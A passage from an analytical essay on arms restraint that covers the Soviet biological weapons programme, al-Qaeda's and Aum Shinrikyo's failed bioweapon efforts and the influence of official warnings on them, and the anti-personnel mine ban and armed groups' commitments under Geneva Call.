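CISSM dates the Soviet decision to expand the programme to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved it, months before Soviet diplomats signed the treaty. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) puts the decision between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. The expansion added a plan to use genetic engineering and a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which took its orders from the military.

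The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax over part of the city and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned little for certain until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American ambassadors protested about the programme at a meeting in May 1990, according to a Soviet diplomat's notes published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had broken the treaty. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to denying it.

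Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from people who worked in it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent about a decade on the standard history, published in 2012. They interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book by the Federation of American Scientists. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, describes twenty years of growth that began, "ironically", with Moscow's endorsement of the treaty.

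There is little doubt that the programme existed and was very large. Defectors have reasons to make their secrets sound important, but Yeltsin's admission supports their central claim. The reasons for the programme are much less certain. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions, and the relevant archives remain closed.

### Why the signal failed

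The United States made some effort to convince others that it had given up biological weapons. It let journalists watch the disposal of its stocks and began turning Army laboratories into centres for cancer research. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to see the conversion and complained that the visit was superficial. The visit came too late to matter much, because the Soviet government had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention and had probably approved the expansion of its own weapons programme.

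A longer tour would not have settled the question either. An inspector can count missile silos, but biological weapons research looks much like medical research and can take place almost anywhere. Zilinskas describes a story that circulated in Moscow, that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Visiting a closed laboratory could not disprove this. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that CIA employees had kept a small store of toxin despite Nixon's order. Although this was not a weapons programme, the discovery would hardly have reassured anyone who already suspected one.

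It is hard to tell who in Moscow believed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended KGB briefings that made this claim, and some thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the Soviet intelligence services had enough information to know that the American programme had ended, but may not have passed it on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for the weapons they wanted.

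Public Soviet accusations are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. During the Korean War, Soviet officials accused the United States of waging germ warfare, and the University of Maryland presentation cites Central Committee documents from 1953 that explain how the charges were fraudulent. Later accusations could also have been fraudulent.

Several influential people wanted the programme regardless of what the Americans were doing. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded the state to suppress genetics, and by the late 1960s Soviet biology was far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. According to Pasechnik, who had heard about the memorandum from friends but had not read it, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to urge it to apply the new biotechnology to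 weapons. In another story, Ovchinnikov says that the Central Committee would not pay for ten drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas warns that this may be apocryphal, though several scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain power and funds.

The main advocate in the armed forces was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, reported that the programme had achieved so little by the late 1960s that military leaders considered ending it. Many senior officers thought that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Ovchinnikov's proposal gave Smirnov a reason to keep it going and enlarge it. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* likewise attributes the programme's survival to a small group of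 senior scientists and the military directorate responsible for it.

Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision could have strengthened the position of Soviet officers who saw no use for biological weapons, because the Americans had reached the same conclusion. If so, the American example had an effect in Moscow in the direction that supporters of restraint would hope for, although those officers lost the argument.

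Their opponents could also argue that American disarmament made the weapons more attractive. Zilinskas thinks that the Soviet General Staff valued biological weapons partly for surprise, since an enemy that did not know about them would not prepare a defence. Surprise is most valuable when other states have stopped working on the weapons and nobody is allowed to inspect. The treaty therefore increased the advantage of cheating, though a state that cheated still faced American nuclear weapons.

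Nixon's renunciation was also a fairly weak signal of sincerity, because his own advisers had told him that the weapons were not worth much, and giving up something of little value is unconvincing to anyone who knows that. He could have made a more convincing offer by inviting Soviet inspectors to visit American laboratories at short notice over a period of years.

Even this might not have been enough. Ovchinnikov's case rested on what American scientists could soon do with genetic engineering, and no inspection can rule out a future programme. Many of the interviewed scientists thought the weapons were meant for use against China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969, and American restraint did nothing to ease Soviet fear of China. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, may also have had domestic reasons for supporting the programme, since he was pursuing better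 relations with Washington and needed to show his critics that he was still building up the armed forces.

### American disinformation

While Nixon's officials were trying to convince the world that the United States had given up biological weapons, other American officials were feeding Soviet intelligence false reports that it had kept a clandestine programme. The best-known account is *Polyakov's Run* (2000), by Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst. It describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans, and other sources passed on the reports. In January 1973, at about the time the reports arrived, Soviet leaders intensified their own biological weapons work.

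The Americans had run a similar operation with chemical weapons. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints a second-hand report of a 2001 talk in which Garthoff mentioned it. An American sergeant named Cassidy, who pretended to spy for the Soviet Union, supplied false information meant to lead Soviet scientists into fruitless research. The Americans presumably hoped that the Soviet Union would waste money it could otherwise spend on useful research. But a rival misled in this way may still discover something useful, or conclude that it must have the weapon because its enemy does.

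Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the biological deception "a horrendous mistake" but, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News, say only that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. According to the Federation of American Scientists' review, the deception may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. Nobody has produced a Soviet document in which an official cites the false reports as a reason for expanding the programme.

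If Soviet leaders approved the expansion by the end of 1971, the deceptive reports that arrived around January 1973 could not have caused that decision, though they could have affected how much money followed. Earlier reports might have influenced the decision, but accounts differ on when the operation began. Soviet interest certainly did not depend on these reports. Garthoff found an index entry for a secret decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme, which was real at the time, but he could not obtain the decree itself.

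Soviet intelligence was already inclined to exaggerate American capabilities, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons to accept any report that suited them, so the false reports probably made a modest difference, enlarging a programme that would have existed without them. They may have mattered most with the sceptical generals, who could dismiss a scientist's speculation more easily than a report from a trusted spy. Spreading them was a strange policy, because the United States gained from its renunciation only if other governments believed it.

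Americans also encouraged the Soviet programme without intending to deceive anyone. Soon after the Second World War, the American scientist Theodor Rosebury published an article and a book about biological warfare. Some Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these publications were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. This looks like a clear case of the attention effect, which may also have influenced al-Qaeda half a century later. In 1970 an American military journal published a speculative article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have been a sign of official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers assumed the same was true in America.

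Nixon had stopped American scientists from developing new designs, but his successors also supplied old ones to other countries by declassifying many documents from the former programme during the 1970s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that a Soviet munition closely resembled one described in those documents. American officials reclassified many of them in 2001, when it was much too late to recall the copies.

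### Other states

Nearly 190 states now belong to the Biological Weapons Convention but, as with the nuclear treaty, membership alone is weak evidence of influence. France refused to sign in 1972 because the convention had no means of verification, and did not join until 1984, yet it banned biological weapons under its own law in June 1972. French leaders evidently thought the weapons were not worth having, even if they did not trust other countries to give them up. Nixon's decision may have helped persuade them, but they could easily have reached that view alone.

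Other governments also signed the treaty and then started biological weapons programmes. Iraq signed in 1972, started a covert programme in 1974 and did not ratify the treaty until after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa ratified in 1975 and set up a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in the early 1980s. Its officers said they feared chemical attacks by Soviet-backed forces in Angola, though the programme also made poisons for killing opponents of apartheid. It closed in the 1990s as apartheid ended. Neither government seems to have cared much whether the United States had biological weapons. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia and North Korea, which are also members of the treaty, have offensive programmes. Both countries deny this.

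Inspections might have caught some of this, but they are no guarantee. United Nations inspectors had unusually wide powers in Iraq after 1991, yet they did not establish until 1995 that the country had produced biological weapons. Members of the Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because American officials thought it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

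The Soviet case shows that restraint nobody could verify did not stop a determined rival, but the restraint may still have influenced other governments. A government that dropped a plan to develop biological weapons because of Nixon's decision would have left little trace, for the same reason that successful threats of sanctions are hard to find. The Soviet Union is also a poor test of Meselson's argument, which was about poor states without nuclear weapons. Few such states are known to have built biological arsenals, which fits his prediction but also fits the American reviewers' view that the weapons had little military use.

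The renunciation does not seem to have harmed the United States much either. Its scientists continued to work on vaccines and other defences, it kept its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in war. The greatest risk was that Soviet scientists would develop a weapon against which Americans had no defence. Keeping an American arsenal would not have removed that risk, because biological weapons do not protect people from infection.

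## Al-Qaeda, Aum Shinrikyo and where terrorists got the idea of mass-casualty weapons

By the late 1990s the United States had had no biological weapons for about 25 years, but its officials often talked about their fear that terrorists would make them. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of the group's military committee, about a book he was reading on such weapons. He said al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make. The message, which René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote at length in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, seems to be a clear example of the attention effect.

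The message survived by chance. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter who needed a new computer in Kabul in late 2001, paid $1,100 for two that turned out to come from al-Qaeda's office. According to ArtsJournal (2004), someone had stolen them the night before the city fell. Zawahiri had been the main user of one of them, which held nearly a thousand documents. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that an American intelligence official had confirmed al-Qaeda's apparent use of a computer the Journal bought. The message is probably genuine, though one hard drive is a small sample of what al-Qaeda's leaders said to each other.

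### The Yogurt project

Zawahiri and Atef began work in May 1999 on a project they called al-Zabadi, Arabic for yogurt, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. That was about three to five times the $756 mobile-phone bill that Zawahiri demands a subordinate explain in another document, reproduced in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office*.

Zawahiri put an Egyptian chemical engineer known as Abu Khabab in charge. According to computer files cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD*, he made "significant progress" within months. But *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) reports that after several months Zawahiri considered the investment "wasted effort and money".

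In his April message, Zawahiri had argued that hiring a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. Al-Qaeda found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. He used his professional standing to visit a laboratory, apparently in Britain, and tried to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and vaccines to protect the staff. He got neither, complained about how little money he had, and was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

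His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. Al-Qaeda recruited him through an allied group in South-East Asia. Sufaat had worked near Kandahar for several months when the American invasion of Afghanistan ended the project in late 2001. Malaysian police arrested him that December.

Accounts differ on how far al-Qaeda got. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains. Leitenberg concludes from Ahmed's declassified letters and other evidence that al-Qaeda never had a strain that could cause disease. A presidential commission reported in March 2005 that the programme was more advanced than American intelligence had thought, but admitted doubts about the reliability of its information.

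Leitenberg's conclusion seems safer. Ahmed wanted more money from al-Qaeda, so he had reason to exaggerate his progress, yet he reported failure. The evidence on Sufaat's later work is weaker because it comes largely from captured colleagues, but one of them told interrogators that Sufaat had not obtained a usable strain either. Official claims need particular care. In 2002 the CIA director, George Tenet, told the Senate that bin Laden was "pursuing" a sophisticated research programme. A year later he said that bin Laden had a sophisticated capability, and that he had said so the year before.

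### How much one message can prove

Leitenberg links Zawahiri's remark to William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Pita and Gunaratna mention an allegation that a photograph of this was found in Afghanistan, but they trace the allegation to an earlier book by Leitenberg, so it is not independent evidence for his account.

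Tenet thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after March 1995, when the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Both explanations could be right. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (1999) attributes Washington's concern about biological terrorism largely to the discovery that Aum had also worked on biological weapons. Aum may therefore have alarmed American officials, and Zawahiri may then have noticed their alarm. If so, al-Qaeda got the idea that biological weapons were easy to make indirectly from Aum's program, even though that program had failed.

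American warnings can at most explain why al-Qaeda turned to biological weapons, not why it wanted weapons of mass destruction in the first place. *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (Wesley 2005) cites a defector's testimony that the group tried to buy uranium for $1.5 million in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994, before the Tokyo attack and about four years before Cohen's broadcast. The price was at least 375 times the budget of the Yogurt project.

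They may not have been necessary even for that. Zawahiri was a surgeon, and the Tokyo attack was news worldwide, so he might well have thought of biological weapons within a year or two anyway. He was also writing to a colleague whose support he wanted, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for acquiring it. He could have made that argument even if he had first heard of the weapons elsewhere.

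Still, it would be odd to dismiss what he wrote, since he had no obvious reason to invent an American role in a private message. He also listed further reading, including *Peace or Pestilence* by Theodor Rosebury, the American scientist whose publications had impressed Soviet weapons scientists too. The warnings most likely moved biological weapons up al-Qaeda's list and made them look cheap. The group started with $4,000, which suggests it didn't expect the work to be difficult.

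Hoaxes may be better evidence that publicity influences people, because they require almost no skill. Leitenberg compared five databases that together cover nearly the whole twentieth century and found very few real biological attacks but many hoaxes. He blames the hoaxes on official and media alarm after 1996. A second wave of tens of thousands of hoaxes worldwide followed the anthrax letters of 2001. The timing supports him, but the second wave followed a real attack, which the press would have covered even if officials had said nothing.

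### Deterrence and other motives

Some of al-Qaeda's leaders said they wanted these weapons as a deterrent, the reason governments usually give. Wesley describes a manuscript, purportedly by a member of the group's ruling council, which recounts an early debate about how to deter the United States. The leaders thought a nuclear weapon would be the most convincing deterrent and put Atef in charge of getting one. In November 2001 bin Laden claimed to have succeeded: "We have the weapons as a deterrent." He was almost certainly bluffing. Harmouch quotes a 2023 book by Saif al-Adel, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, who says possessing such weapons is the only way to deter America, Europe and Russia.

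If these statements are sincere, the demand route applies to al-Qaeda as well as to North Korea. But it is hard to see what the United States could have given up to change al-Qaeda's mind. It had already renounced biological weapons, and Zawahiri wanted them anyway. Another senior figure, Abu Muhammad al-Masri, justified using prohibited weapons by pointing to American use of depleted uranium and white phosphorus in Iraq. If the United States had not used those, he could have cited other weapons that it had used.

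Zawahiri's message also fits poorly with deterrence. He liked that defenders often notice a germ attack only days later, when there are more victims. Late detection helps someone who plans to use the weapon, but a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it beforehand.

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on al-Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction, suggests a simpler motive in a paper for the Belfer Center. He thinks al-Qaeda probably meant anthrax to match the effect of a nuclear bomb, which it doubted it could get. If he is right, the difficulty of buying uranium was part of why al-Qaeda sought anthrax. Controls on one weapon can redirect a determined group to another, though anthrax also proved too difficult for al-Qaeda.

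Norms had some influence even on al-Qaeda. According to Wesley, its leaders disagreed about how sympathisers and others would react to a mass-casualty attack, although the objections seem to have lost force later. Yoram Schweitzer, an Israeli terrorism specialist cited by Leitenberg, lists four things that discourage terrorist groups from considering biological weapons: dependence on a state, concern about local supporters, concern about international supporters, and concern for the group's own survival. Al-Qaeda and Aum cared less about these than most groups do, so they are a poor guide to how most armed groups would respond.

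Germs can attract terrorists' attention without a state saying anything about them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, al-Qaeda commented on the ruined economies of major nations and on armies pinned down by an invisible enemy.

### Whether officials should have kept quiet

Leitenberg thinks that American officials harmfully exaggerated the danger. Between 1995 and 2001, the usual claim was that a biological attack was a matter of when, not whether. He objects that the way officials described the threat could affect whether an attack happened, and that inflated predictions created interest "in the wrong audiences". *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) says that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. When the review appeared, no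 terrorist group had caused mass casualties with a biological weapon.

The same exaggeration appeared in planning exercises. The scenario for one in January 2005 was that a splinter group of al-Qaeda had produced and spread smallpox. Leitenberg asked a former director of a Western defence laboratory how long it would take just to grow the virus. The former director estimated that experienced microbiologists who had never worked with viruses would need five years, and that a less competent group would need at least ten and might never succeed.

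Gerald Epstein, a security analyst, made the opposing case to Congress in February 2005. He argued that defences take years to build, so what terrorists can do today matters less than what they will be able to do when the defences are ready, and that the necessary skills are spreading. Leitenberg replied that Epstein had described the danger as both inevitable and a few years away, and that an inevitable danger need not be that close.

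Epstein is right that a government has to prepare early, and a democracy can hardly do so in secret, because legislators have to approve the money and doctors need to know which symptoms to look for. But officials didn't need to announce that the weapons were easy to make, which was the part of the message that Zawahiri picked up. They could have said that an attack was unlikely and difficult but serious enough to prepare for. That would have been more accurate, though legislators might have approved less money.

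Exaggeration can also mislead defenders. In 2001 the director of the World Trade Center bought protective suits for his staff after security experts told him to expect a chemical or biological attack.

Exaggeration also had a benefit, because the information that reached al-Qaeda was partly false and the group wasted time acting on it. Bostrom's account of information hazards is restricted to true information, so it doesn't cover this effect. The benefit is a poor argument for exaggerating, since a group with more money and a better biologist might have spent the same time learning.

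### Aum Shinrikyo's money and scientists

Aum was pursuing biological weapons more than seven years before Cohen's broadcast, which shows that a group can form the ambition without any help from American officials. In February 1990 its leader, Shoko Asahara, and his followers stood for parliament and lost badly, and he blamed a conspiracy. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the group set up its first biological weapons laboratories in March and April that year, and in April Asahara taught that mass destruction was needed to purify the world.

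Unlike the Yogurt project, Aum had plenty of money, good equipment bought on the open market, and young scientists and engineers among its recruits. Japan's law on religious organisations gave it tax exemptions and some protection from the authorities. Even so, its biological programme failed. The only anthrax it acquired was a harmless vaccine strain, and its attempts to produce a bacterial toxin were unsuccessful. Its chemists, however, succeeded in making the nerve agent sarin, which members used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway.

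In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues tried to explain the difference. They drew on extensive interviews, including some with members in prison and on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, had written in the late 1990s that biological weapons were "so potent and so cheap". After studying Aum, he thought chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists. He said at the study's launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" that comes from practice (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

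Aum's organisation also hindered its weapons programmes. Its leaders did the key work themselves, and secrecy kept them from using the skills of most members. Danzig and colleagues also found that the strict hierarchy distorted the programmes. Scientists who depend on a leader's favour have little reason to tell him that the germs are harmless.

NTI's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Efforts* summarises a study which found that Aum was undeterred by repeated failures and emboldened because nobody punished its earlier crimes. Japanese police could probably have stopped the group sooner. The government's decision not to act earlier mattered a great deal, but it had nothing to do with setting an example by giving up weapons.

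### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The spores were high quality, far beyond anything Aum or al-Qaeda had achieved. In 2005 Leitenberg called the case the "sole outlier event" and thought its meaning depended on who was responsible.

The FBI concluded in 2008 that the anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biological defence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. Investigators relied partly on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask that Ivins controlled. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed this work and reported in 2011 that the scientific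 evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory, and it did not clear him.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, he got his material, equipment and practical skill from the American government. President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons had left defensive research in place, and defending against anthrax requires people who can handle it. Investigators also suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for a struggling vaccine programme. If so, public fear of biological attack was part of his purpose, and the case involved both the supply route and something like the attention effect. This motive is more speculative than the attribution, which is itself uncertain.

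### What terrorists got from states

Much of the written knowledge came from earlier state decisions that nobody could reverse by the 1990s. German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, and the German military developed it as a weapon. In an al-Qaeda camp, American forces found 11 books and 21 scientific papers on germs or biological weapons, nearly all from the 1950s and 1960s. New secrecy in 1999 would not have removed them from libraries. Harmouch argues that cheap laboratory tools and AI models that can write out instructions have since lowered the barriers. Her argument calls for some caution because she runs a consultancy that advises governments on such threats. Aum's trouble, moreover, was not a shortage of instructions.

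The supply of ordinary laboratory equipment depended little on governments, because companies sold it to almost anyone. But the US Defense Department added to it between October 1999 and March 2003, when it sold surplus laboratory equipment and 286,000 protective suits at about a tenth of the original price. Middlemen resold some of the goods abroad. The sales began while Cohen was defence secretary. Nobody has shown that terrorists received any of this equipment, and they could have bought the same things elsewhere.

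Laboratories could, however, refuse to supply dangerous strains, and both groups failed to get one. In the Combating Terrorism Center article, Pita and Gunaratna found no evidence that any state had ever supplied a terrorist group with a biological weapon, and they note that a state caught doing so would risk massive retaliation. Deterring states may therefore limit what a terrorist group can get, even if the group itself doesn't fear retaliation.

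Scientists' own choices also mattered. Ahmed would not do the laboratory work. After the invasion, Sufaat approached an associate's relative who worked at an Indonesian microbiology institute, but the relative refused to help. Aum tried to hire Russian weapons engineers in 1994 and failed. Either conscience or fear of arrest could explain these refusals, but each left a group without the experienced people it needed.

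Government programmes train many of the people who have these skills. A state that gives up biological weapons trains fewer of them, but if the FBI was right about Ivins, even a purely defensive programme carries some risk. In the four years after the anthrax letters, the United States appropriated almost $30 billion for defence against biological attack, part of which funded a large expansion of biodefence research.

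## The anti-personnel mine ban and armed groups

Most armed groups have more to lose from a bad reputation than al-Qaeda or Aum Shinrikyo did, so they are a fairer test of whether a norm can influence someone who ignores threats. The longest-running test concerns anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them.

Under the Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. The convention gained 122 signatories in December 1997 and took effect in March 1999, and opponents of autonomous weapons have since taken it as a model. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it makes no exception for great powers. It covers home-made mines if the victim sets them off, but not anti-vehicle mines or remotely detonated bombs.

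Only states can join the mine ban treaty. Governments seldom want rebels at treaty conferences, and rebels can reasonably ask why they should follow rules that their enemy agreed to without them. According to Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?*, some groups don't know what the laws of war require of them.

### How an armed group gives its word

In 2000, members of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that had pushed for the treaty, founded Geneva Call to bring armed groups under the same rules. They wrote a Deed of Commitment, which works like this:

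1. Geneva Call approaches a group's leaders and tries to persuade them to give up mines.
2. The leaders sign the Deed, and the government of the canton of Geneva acts as its guardian.
3. The group promises never to use, make, acquire, transfer or stockpile anti-personnel mines or other explosives that a victim sets off. It also agrees to cooperate in destroying stocks, clearing mines and helping victims.
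4. The group lets Geneva Call check whether it is keeping its word.
5. If the group breaks its word, Geneva Call may say so in public.

The only penalty for breaking the commitment is publicity. The text reprinted in Geneva Call's *Deed of Commitment* (2023) also states that signing does not change a group's legal status, which presumably makes the talks easier for governments to tolerate. Geneva Call does some of the checking on site, and the cover photograph of its progress report (2007) shows staff inspecting a signatory's military stockpiles. Signatories also meet occasionally to review what they have done. Geneva Call's *Summary Report* (2014) records that 36 armed groups, some of which had not signed, sent people to the third meeting.

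The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* counts at least 70 armed groups that have promised since 1997 to stop using mines, 48 of them through the Deed and most of the others in their own declarations. Some have since split, dissolved or joined a government. No group made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025, so the 15 commitments that Geneva Call secured in 2025 were probably mostly about other subjects, such as protecting children.

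Geneva Call (2008) reported that signatories had destroyed more than 16,000 stockpiled mines by late 2008, but acknowledged that this was few compared with what states hold. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, destroyed the last of its 20,493 mines in January 2019, Geneva Call reports. Members of the convention have destroyed more than 55 million, about 2,700 times as many. But few guerrilla groups ever had a large stockpile, and destroying one is much harder to fake than signing a document.

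Geneva Call says that signatories have "mainly respected" their promises. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) concluded from experience with the Deed that such arrangements can improve compliance with at least some humanitarian rules. These judgements come from Geneva Call itself and from two people with ties to it. Even if they are accurate, the Deed may not have caused the compliance, because the groups that sign may be the ones with little use for mines, just as many members of the nuclear treaty never wanted the bomb. Polisario, for example, signed in 2005, during a long ceasefire with Morocco. A convincing test would follow similar groups through the same war and compare those that had signed with those that had not.

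### Who gives up mines and who keeps them

Some groups seem to have signed the Deed in the hope of recognition. Polisario's self-declared state belongs to the African Union but cannot join the convention because it has no official standing at the United Nations. Signing the Deed at least let Polisario act like the government it claims to be. Movements that expect to win also have a practical reason to give up mines, since they expect to inherit the minefields. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed in 2001, and ten years later it was governing an independent South Sudan, which joined the convention.

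Groups that depend on local people have a further reason to stop using mines, since most of the victims are civilians, but many compromise instead. Maoist insurgents in India have warned villagers about mined areas and admitted that one of their mines killed a villager, but they still lay mines. Controlling territory doesn't guarantee that a group will give up mines either. In May 2024 the Arakan Army, one of the ethnic armies fighting Myanmar's military government, took over the border with Bangladesh, opened paths through the minefields and charged people to use them. One woman told the campaign's researchers that she and her brother had each paid 10,000 kyat, a little under five dollars.

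Groups that keep mines often have a sound military reason, because mines are cheap and let a few fighters slow a much larger force. The Deed also applies whatever the enemy does, which is hard to accept in Myanmar, where the army has laid mines every year since the campaign began its annual reports in 1999.

An armed group's leaders can keep a promise to give up mines while some of its fighters break it, as happened in Colombia. The FARC, once the country's largest rebel army, renounced mines in a peace accord, but factions that rejected the accord kept using them. The government's database lists 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024, 13% more than in 2023, with 708 attributed to these factions and 164 to the ELN, another rebel army.

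The Deed allows groups to keep their explosives, and even their roadside bombs, as long as a fighter watches the road and sets off the bomb. Many of the devices that local media in Myanmar call landmines work this way. A norm against a weapon is probably easier to accept when a similar weapon is still allowed.

### Factory-made and home-made mines

The convention also affects the supply of mines to armed groups, whether or not those groups promise to give them up. Human Rights Watch's *Landmine stockpiles and their destruction* (2019) reports that states had destroyed more than 12 million mines when the convention took effect and 37.3 million by 2004. Armed groups can no longer loot or buy those mines. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines listed 12 states outside the convention that still made them or had not ruled out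 doing so, and only four of these seemed to be actively producing them. Open sales between governments had nearly stopped.

Many armed groups now make their own mines. Home-made mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other kind of explosive device the campaign counted. They caused 1,530 in 2025, again the most of any device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026).

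Restricting supply did not stop armed groups from laying mines, since they could use home-made ones, but it probably reduced how many they could lay. Somebody has to build each home-made mine, while an army can scatter factory-made ones by rocket. The casualty figures cannot prove that the restrictions had this effect, because groups might have switched to home-made mines anyway as bomb-making skills spread during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

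Factory-made mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Armies are probably responsible for most of the increase, since Russia and Myanmar have both laid mines on a large scale.

*Landmine Monitor 2026*, summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. That was 10% more than in 2024 (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). The total is a poor guide to how many new mines were laid. In Syria, for example, casualties rose by more than half because refugees were walking home across old minefields.

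The governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea used anti-personnel mines in the latest reporting period. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists 12 countries where armed groups newly used them, and also describes widespread use by militias in Myanmar. Ten of those 12 countries belong to the convention. A government's membership evidently does not restrain the rebels on its territory, as opponents of such bans would predict.

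### States that never joined

Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) counts 35 states outside the convention, including China, India and the United States. Many of them express support for it. In December 2024, 173 countries voted for a United Nations resolution in its favour, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. Singapore, which has not joined, voted in favour while defending its right to own mines. Such votes commit states to very little, so what these states do with their mines is better evidence of how far they support the ban.

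The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the convention, so the convention cannot have been the cause. After the 1991 Gulf War, its forces are known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2022 the Biden administration said it would not export mines or help anyone do what the convention prohibits, except in connection with Korea. This restraint was fairly easy for American forces, which usually fight by moving quickly and find that mines get in their way, though the norm against mines may also have influenced a country that never accepted the treaty. When Ukraine wanted mines in late 2024, the same administration sent some.

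The Trump administration reversed the earlier limits in 2025, according to *Landmine Monitor 2026* as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Independent researchers have published images suggesting that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The White House refused to comment. The convention does not cover antivehicle mines, so their use would not prove that American forces had resumed using antipersonnel mines, though the air-dropped system in question was designed to scatter both.

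### Five withdrawals and a suspension

No country had left the convention before 2025. That March, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because of the threat from Russia, and Finland announced in April that it intended to leave. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026). Poland left on 20 February, and the convention now has 162 members.

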